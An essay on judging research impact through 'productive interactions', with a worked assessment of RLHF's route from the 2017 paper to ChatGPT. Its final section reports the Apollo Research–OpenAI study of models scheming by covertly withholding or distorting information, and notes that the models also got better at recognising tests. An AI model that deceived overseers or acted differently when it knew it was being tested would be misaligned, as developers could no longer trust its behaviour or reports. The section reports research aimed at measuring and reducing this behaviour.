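Muhonen, Benneworth and Olmos-Peñuela (2019), in *From productive interactions to impact pathways*, compared 60 examples of impact from the social sciences and humanities to find out how research had reached society. The examples came through ENRESSH, a European network on research evaluation in those fields. The questionnaires behind the study, described in De Jong's *Report on STSM 2.2* (2017), covered 17 countries and recorded who the key actors were, how they interacted, what helped or hindered them, and the evidence that the research was relevant.

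*From productive interactions to impact pathways* identifies twelve pathways, based on the type of knowledge, the aims of the research, the interactions and the people who benefited. They fall into four groups:

- dissemination, where researchers spread their results;
- co-creation, where researchers and users produce knowledge together;
- responses to a change in society;
- efforts to drive such a change.

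According to Schneider, Giger and colleagues in *Transdisciplinary co-production of knowledge and sustainability transformations*, the individual pathways range from the classic pipeline, in which application follows research, to public engagement, commercialisation and building new communities of experts.

The typology can prevent an evaluator from expecting the same interactions of every project. A group that publishes a free software tool may reach its users without meeting any of them, while a group that designs a safety test with an AI laboratory needs regular meetings. Few meetings would be a bad sign only for the second group.

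The twelve pathways don't show which kinds of interaction work best, because all 60 examples were successes. Many other projects may have followed the same pathways and had no impact. Sustainability research has a similar gap. Schneider and colleagues note that many people credit joint research by scientists and users with advancing sustainability, but that there is little evidence of how much it does.

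### Selection on success

Studying only successful projects can mislead. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects, and 80 of them have productive interactions.

| | Impact | No impact | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With interactions | 20 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| Without interactions | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |
| All projects | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25% |

Interactions occurred in 20 of the 25 successes and 60 of the 75 failures, which is 80% of each group. Projects succeeded equally often with and without interactions, so knowing that a project had them wouldn't help anyone predict its impact. Someone who studied only the successes could mistake the 80% for strong evidence that interactions lead to impact.

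The share of successes with interactions can be high even when projects with interactions are less likely to succeed. If 10 of the 20 projects without interactions had succeeded, their success rate would have been 50%, twice that of the projects with interactions. Yet 20 of the 30 successes, or 67%, would still have had interactions. An evaluator needs to know about the failures to tell these situations apart.

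SIAMPI's practice of tracing impacts back to researchers has this weakness. The ICT comparison is better in this respect because it included the medical protocol.

Even a study of every project could mistake interactions for a cause of impact when they are only a sign of it. Barker and colleagues found that interactions were more productive when the researcher wanted to have an impact and the stakeholder felt some urgency. Either could lead to both more interactions and more impact. The kind of research matters too, such as whether an alignment project is on training methods or theory.

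| | Impact with interactions | Impact without interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 16 of 40 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Theory | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All projects | 17 of 50 (34%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

Overall, projects with interactions succeed about twice as often as projects without them, but within each kind of research, interactions make no difference. The overall difference arises because researchers who work on training methods talk to laboratories more, and laboratories can use their results sooner.

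Interactions would still have some predictive value here, because an evaluator who knew nothing else about a project could reasonably expect more impact from one that had them. But if the funder made the theorists hold meetings, nobody's impact would increase, and the prediction would get worse because meetings would no longer distinguish the two kinds of research.

To test properly whether interactions predict impact, evaluators would list all the projects in a programme at the start, record their interactions over the first few years, and later ask independent people about impact. The 60 projects of the Alignment Project, the British-led fund for alignment research, would be suitable but might be too few. Suppose half of them had productive interactions early on, and 12 of those 30 later had an impact, compared with 6 of the other 30. The difference would be 20 percentage points, with a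 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 43, which includes zero. Evaluators would probably need to combine several programmes and compare similar kinds of research within them.

### National protocols and application forms

Governments and funders adopted these ideas without waiting for such a test. *Rethinking the Role of Productive Interactions in Explaining SSH Research Societal Impacts* (Benneworth, Castro-Martínez and colleagues, 2022) describes how societal impact gradually became more important in Dutch evaluations. The first Standard Evaluation Protocol named it as a policy goal, the second explained how to evaluate it, and since 2010 evaluators have given it serious weight. The paper dates the first two protocols to 2000 and 2005, although the protocols' titles give the periods 2003–2009 and 2009–2015.

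The protocol for 2015–2021 asked committees to score each research unit from 1 to 4 on research quality, relevance to society and viability. The current one, the Strategy Evaluation Protocol 2021–2027, keeps these criteria but drops the scores. Committees now write an assessment of each unit in light of its own aims and strategy. This is much closer to what Spaapen and van Drooge wanted from productive interactions, since a committee can discuss what a unit learned from its users without reducing it to a number. Evaluations after 2027 will need a new protocol, and restoring scores would renew the temptation to count interactions.

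Research funders face a different problem, because they must choose between projects that haven't started. De Jong and Muhonen (2018), in *Who benefits from ex-ante societal impact evaluation in the European funding arena*, observe that funders increasingly use societal impact as a criterion. De Jong and colleagues reported in 2022 that, by 2021, the Dutch Research Council and the health funder ZonMw were using productive interactions to explain to applicants what they meant by impact and how to plan for it.

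SIAMPI's members had encouraged this use. The EU asked applicants about their expected impact, and Barker and colleagues advised it to look for activities that would contribute to that impact, in addition to considering what researchers promised. In their article on ICT, de Jong and colleagues proposed that reviewers judge how well applicants describe the interactions they will need and whether they have adequate plans to create them.

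But planned interactions may not happen. An applicant can name a company that never replies. A 2014 study by Laurens Hessels and others, which the climate survey cites, looked at the 37 Dutch research programmes that the government funded in 2003, including Climate changes Spatial Planning. It found that users' involvement closely matched the proposals, although users sometimes contributed less money than expected. This suggests that applicants can forecast involvement reasonably well, but it doesn't show that involvement leads to impact.

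De Jong and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that the concept has "limited value when studying impact prospectively". They meant that it helps explain how an impact came about, but not which conditions allow interactions to happen. Their examples of these "enabling conditions" include practical support from universities and money from funders for activities aimed at impact. If a funder wants researchers to spend a month helping users after a project ends, it should pay for that month. The lead researcher on the medical protocol might have acted differently with such funding.

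### From interactions to counts

Benneworth and colleagues complain that the concept "became dulled into a process of 'counting interactions'". Muhonen and colleagues had made the same complaint three years earlier. They thought that evaluators should look at the changes interactions bring about, and that a count treats a passing contact and a lasting change as equal.

Benneworth and colleagues propose looking for three things instead. "Coupling" means researchers and users work together for a shared purpose. "Progress" means the work helps both sides, for example by giving researchers a new question and users a better product. "Structuration" is a lasting change in how research or society works, such as a new profession, curriculum or regulation. Suppose an outside group and an AI laboratory develop a test for deception together. The joint work is coupling. There is progress if the test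 reveals a failure that the laboratory fixes and the group then studies, and structuration if regulators later require all laboratories to run such tests. Counting interactions would capture only the meetings at which this work began.

The complaint doesn't apply to every use of the approach. SIAMPI's case studies and the assessment of nudging in Dutch colleges were written accounts. Counting is tempting when someone has to compare many projects quickly, because totals are easy to produce and look objective.

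Counting interactions could rank research badly, as the ICT projects show. The Ambient Kitchen would easily come first because it dealt with charities, companies, council members, students, journalists and a large panel of volunteers. The forensic-software project would come near the bottom because it had only one direct stakeholder, the company. Yet the software was already on sale around the world, while the kitchen's full impact was still to come.

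Counting also gives researchers a reason to hold meetings just to raise their score. Suppose a funder scores alignment groups by how often they talk to laboratory staff. One group holds 40 short calls, and no laboratory tries its method. Another holds two meetings, after which a laboratory spends a month testing its work. The first group scores 20 times as high, so the second has a reason to arrange calls it doesn't need the following year. If 50 groups each want 40 calls, laboratory staff have to take 2,000 calls or refuse some, and groups without friends at a laboratory will probably be refused first.

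Evidence that researchers behave this way is limited. The climate survey raised a concern about "window dressing", where a project gives users a role on paper but no influence. It concluded that this was not widespread, because even the academic projects reported considerable influence by users. But that conclusion relies on the scientists' own reports, and scientists who had involved users only for show would probably not have said so.

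Researchers notice what their employers want. In a study that de Jong and colleagues summarise, de Jong and Corina Balaban interviewed 16 anthropologists and philosophers at four British and Dutch universities. Many had changed their approach to impact, or were considering it, because of what they believed their university's strategy was. This shows that a badly chosen measure could disrupt working relationships that already had some value, though it doesn't show that the researchers staged meetings.

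### The case for process indicators

The main argument for judging interactions rather than impact is fairness. The researchers on the medical protocol couldn't make doctors learn formal logic or persuade hospitals to pay for it. De Jong and colleagues argue that evaluators should look at efforts more than results, because rapid and successful innovation isn't the normal outcome of research. Muhonen and colleagues point out that research without an impact isn't necessarily useless. A project may have no impact because a company closed or an election changed a government's priorities.

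Interactions are also easier to check than predictions of impact. If an alignment group says that a laboratory tried its method in May, an evaluator can ask the laboratory. Nobody can check before the next funding decision whether the group's theory will make AI systems safer in 15 years. A funder who refuses to consider interactions may therefore reward the groups that make the boldest predictions.

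These arguments are good reasons to prefer documented interactions to promises, but they don't establish that interactions predict impact. They also depend on every group having a similar chance to interact. A theorist whose work has no users yet will have little to report, however hard she tries. Evaluators can reduce this unfairness by comparing groups that do similar research and by counting other researchers as stakeholders when they are the likely next users.

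The incentive to stage meetings depends on how the evaluator asks for evidence. A funder could ask each group to describe at most three interactions, what the stakeholder tried to do as a result, and what happened next. A fourth meeting would then add nothing to the score. The funder could also pick some entries at random and ask the stakeholders to confirm them, so a group that described a courtesy call as a trial would risk its reputation. Each group could also report one failed attempt and explain why it failed, without losing marks. Over several rounds, these reports would give the funder a record of failures, which studies of successes lack.

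## A worked assessment: reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version in 2017, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. Few lines of alignment research have such a long public record. One of the method's main developers has also publicly debated critics about whether the work did more good than harm.

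### How the method works

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a rule for it, so RLHF trains a system on their choices instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested this on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A program called the reward model learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices. The simulated robot or game-playing program then learned to behave in ways that scored highly.

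The reward model turns two scores into a predicted choice with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores two points more, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

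Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This dataset had about 33,000 prompts.
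3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

They called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

RLHF now plays a smaller part in training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current text November 2026) calls it one piece of "post-training", the work that makes a language model useful after it has learned to predict text. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure. An evaluator therefore can't assume that RLHF matters as much to a 2026 model as it did to ChatGPT in 2022.

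### Drawing the line between teams

The first step of SIAMPI's procedure, listing the channels of interaction, is already difficult for RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, and OpenAI also sold it. If the evaluator treats OpenAI as a single party, the main user of the research isn't an outside stakeholder, and one of the most widely used results of alignment research would have almost no productive interactions.

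It makes more sense to draw the line between teams. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) describes how one team at OpenAI grew out of another. Christiano led the team that used RLHF to train language models to summarise text, and the team refined the results until they seemed ready for use in products. Some members then started applying them in products, and Ryan Lowe eventually led that work, which became a separate team. ChatGPT came from the reinforcement learning team led by OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman, according to Manke at the University of California, Berkeley. An evaluator could treat Christiano's team as the researchers, and Lowe's and Schulman's as the stakeholders.

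The teams overlapped. At least ten of the 20 people who wrote the InstructGPT paper are also named in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement. One of them, Schulman, helped to develop the research and then led a team that used it. It is better to test whether the second team had its own goal and could have chosen another method, because counting meetings between teams that share so many members would be pointless.

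Schulman's team passes this test because it used RLHF to help solve a problem of its own. In a 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman said he had been working on a system that answered questions by browsing the web. People naturally ask follow-up questions, so his team decided that the next version should hold a conversation.

OpenAI's customers were also stakeholders who influenced the research. Most of the prompts in the InstructGPT data came from customers who had tried an earlier version, so the model learned to do what those customers wanted. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards OpenAI's networks. In SIAMPI's terms, the prompts were an indirect interaction through which knowledge passed from customers to researchers.

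### The record

The table lists the main interactions and grades the evidence on the same scale as other claims of influence, from "reported" to "documented".

| Date | Parties | Kind of interaction | Resulting change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | Direct: joint research | None yet outside research | Joint authorship documented |
| Early 2021 | Jan Leike, from DeepMind to OpenAI | Personnel move | He took over the alignment team | Move corroborated; effect on products not established |
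| 2021 | Other machine learning researchers | Indirect: the 2017 paper | They built a benchmark on its method | Documented, but academic use |
| 2021–22 | OpenAI's alignment team, product staff and customers | Direct within OpenAI; indirect through customers' prompts | InstructGPT went from a trial to the default model for developers | Documented, but the default models used a slightly different method |
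| 2021–22 | Former OpenAI staff and Anthropic | Personnel moves | Anthropic trained its own models with RLHF | Moves documented; influence reported |
| 2022 | OpenAI's instruction-following and GPT-4 teams | Direct, and indirect through shared software | The first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the InstructGPT tools | Reported by Schulman |
| November 2022 | OpenAI's alignment and ChatGPT teams | Direct through shared staff; indirect through shared data | OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF | Documented |

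The table lists no financial interactions, because one company paid both the researchers and the main users. OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, but they supplied data for the research rather than using it.

OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that, after more than a year of trials, InstructGPT models had become the default for developers who used its service. The company called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product, and cited the 2017 paper as part of that research. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) also reported the change, but it quoted Leike, so it adds little independent evidence.

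According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the models that developers received had learned from the same human feedback, but through "a similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI had not yet described. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, citing OpenAI's index of its models, say that a later version, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating the answers that reviewers had rated highest. They add that its successor, text-davinci-003, used reinforcement learning against a reward model and came out a few days before ChatGPT. An evaluator should therefore record that human feedback had changed the product by January 2022, but shouldn't assume that the full method had.

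ChatGPT is a less doubtful case. OpenAI (2022) announced that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF "using the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. The announcement came five and a half years after the 2017 paper, a far shorter lag than the 17 years people often quote for medical research.

Two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. According to a footnote in the InstructGPT paper, Amanda Askell had also moved there. In 2022 Anthropic published a study of RLHF, along with a large set of human comparisons. The moves probably explain why Anthropic took up the method so early, but its staff could also have read the 2017 paper. To find out what the moves added, an evaluator would have to ask Anthropic's early employees what they knew that the paper left out. Schulman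 worked at Anthropic later, according to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman and Barret Zoph*, but the company was already using RLHF by then, so his move can't explain why it adopted the method.

**Published papers and data.** The 2017 paper also reached people who had no contact with either laboratory. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for comparing ways to learn from preferences, uses the 2017 paper's formula and training procedure. This academic use doesn't count as societal impact on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released human comparisons that others can use to train reward models. An evaluator could trace the influence of these datasets by searching for models whose developers name them as sources.

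### What counts as contribution

The evidence supports a fairly strong claim that OpenAI's alignment research contributed to how the company trained InstructGPT and ChatGPT. OpenAI's documents connect each step to the one before. Almost all of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting its products as results of safety research. But the link would be hard to invent, because it runs through published methods and named staff over five years.

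An assessment should credit Christiano and colleagues, the researchers whose work they built on, and the team that later applied RLHF to language models at OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014 by Akrour and others, which had handled much simpler tasks. They described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started the larger team that first applied RLHF to language models there.

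It is harder to claim that RLHF caused ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT also used a better underlying model than GPT-3, and it was free and easy to talk to. An evaluator who wants to show more than a contribution needs to know how good the product would have been without RLHF and when someone else would have developed the method.

### What would have happened without it

OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT give the best public evidence on the quality of the product. In about 73% of comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a baseline model trained only to imitate written answers. Feedback clearly helped, but InstructGPT also used more human labour, because people ranked answers for it as well as writing them. If OpenAI had not known about RLHF, it could have used that labour to write more or better examples.

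Schulman thinks such an alternative would have worked fairly well. He told Patel that a developer could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT by repeatedly having people edit the model's answers and training it on the results, though this would not have been easy. Christiano goes further. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations. Both helped develop RLHF, so they know the subject well, but Christiano also has a reason to play down its commercial importance, because critics blame him for it.

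Other comparisons suggest the opposite but are weaker evidence. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* contrasts ChatGPT with Galactica, a chatbot that Meta released two weeks earlier without this kind of training. Meta withdrew Galactica after people complained that it made things up. But Meta had built Galactica for scientific text, so the two products differed in more than their use of feedback. Commenters on Christiano's post made a similar comparison with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023. They were guessing how Microsoft had trained it, and one thought Microsoft had simply done the training badly.

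RLHF also worked well and took little computing, so other companies would probably have tried it eventually. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company that can please its customers more with a much smaller model has a strong commercial reason to use RLHF.

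It is hard to estimate how much later this would have happened. One would usually look at laboratories that had no contact with the original researchers, but few remain because researchers took the method with them when they changed jobs. DeepMind staff helped write the 2017 paper, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Christiano thinks Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Christiano's main critic replies that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

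To judge the counterfactual properly, an evaluator would need three kinds of evidence that OpenAI has not published in full:

- a comparison of RLHF with the best alternative on the same model, with equal human labour for each;
- the product teams' plans from 2019 to 2021, which might show what they intended to do if RLHF failed;
- interviews with developers at laboratories such as Google, which was already building chatbots, about when they first considered RLHF and where they got the idea.

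Even with all this, the answer would be a range of months or years, but that would still be more useful than a verdict that RLHF did or didn't matter.

### Whether the impact was good

Barker and colleagues advise evaluators to include unintended impacts as well as those the funders expected. The most serious criticism of RLHF concerns an unintended impact. Critics think RLHF made AI products more profitable, drew in investment and brought dangerous AI closer, while doing little to make such AI safe.

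Some of the direct effects on users were good. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. However, it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible, because it had learned to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues warned that this could make models easier to misuse.

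Christiano defends his work on RLHF as a way to make more ambitious research possible. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start on harder problems, such as how to judge answers that people can't easily check. Proposed solutions to this problem, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques as RLHF.

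He also thinks the harm was small. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thinks avoiding RLHF would have had a downside too, because people would have underestimated what AI could do for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they caught on.

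Christiano concedes that he expected the more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small models, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well with GPT-3. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on questions that small models could answer.

His main critic in the comments argues that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Both gave numerical estimates, which makes it easier to see where they disagree.

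| Question | Christiano | His main critic |
|---|---|---|
| How much did RLHF matter to ChatGPT's success? | Training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect | It accounts for at least half of ChatGPT's impact |
| How much investment in AI did ChatGPT add? | $10 billion is plausible on a broad definition of AI investment | About $10 billion, or 2–5% of a year's total |
| How much sooner will powerful AI arrive because of ChatGPT's release? | Probably 1 to 4 weeks | Roughly 8 to 16 weeks |

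The two sides ended up fairly close on investment, once it was clear that the critic was counting all spending on AI by large technology companies. They still disagreed about RLHF's share of the effect. If RLHF accounts for half of the critic's 8 to 16 weeks, it brought powerful AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks. RLHF made almost no difference if training on example conversations would have worked as well. These figures are all guesses from early 2023, and neither side offered a way to test them.

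Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable, if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that an evaluator has to weigh the harms against the benefits instead of treating any harm as decisive.

His answer resolves the dilemma, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits. If RLHF arrived a year early, alignment researchers had an extra year to study its weaknesses, and companies had an extra year to sell products that used it. An evaluator needs to use the same counterfactual for both, and can't assume that the benefits depended on Christiano's team while the commercial effects would have happened anyway, or the reverse.

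Interviews and documents can establish that RLHF influenced ChatGPT, and better evidence might narrow the range for how much sooner ChatGPT arrived. But evidence can't determine whether these effects were good, so the evaluator must judge that. Two evaluators could agree that RLHF gave alignment researchers a year's head start and brought powerful AI forward by a month. One might value the year more because researchers learned how training on human judgement fails in practice, while the other might value the lost month more because safety research will be most useful when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

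Assessors would also have to decide how to count the benefits to ordinary users, who got more helpful software. They would have to decide whose preferences matter, too. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers were mostly English speakers in the United States or South-East Asia, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that these were the right people to decide how a model should behave.

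An evaluator should state these judgements openly and show how different ones would change the verdict. The public evidence supports the claim that RLHF had a large influence on AI products and made them more useful. It is unsettled whether RLHF reduced the risk from more powerful systems, and any confident answer would depend mostly on the evaluator's prior views about AI progress.

### Apollo Research and OpenAI

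The line between researcher and user is much clearer when they work for different organisations. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint study of "scheming", in which an AI model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI did most of the training and supplied the infrastructure, while Apollo led the testing and analysis and built environments for training the models. OpenAI also gave Apollo limited access to the private reasoning of two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, for the length of the project.

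Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini to read a set of written principles against covert behaviour and reason about them before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate at which the models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The paper stresses that the training did not eliminate the behaviour. The models had also become better at recognising tests, which may explain part of the fall. On a separate OpenAI test that used more realistic conversations, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

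Both organisations describe the collaboration publicly, and OpenAI clearly made an effort to use Apollo's work. OpenAI also took up the new tests after the study, including them in a pilot of safety evaluations across laboratories and reporting updated results in the system card for GPT-5, and it renewed its partnership with Apollo. In its announcement, OpenAI does not mention using the training method in any model it had released, so an evaluator should record the method as tried and ask OpenAI whether it went any further.
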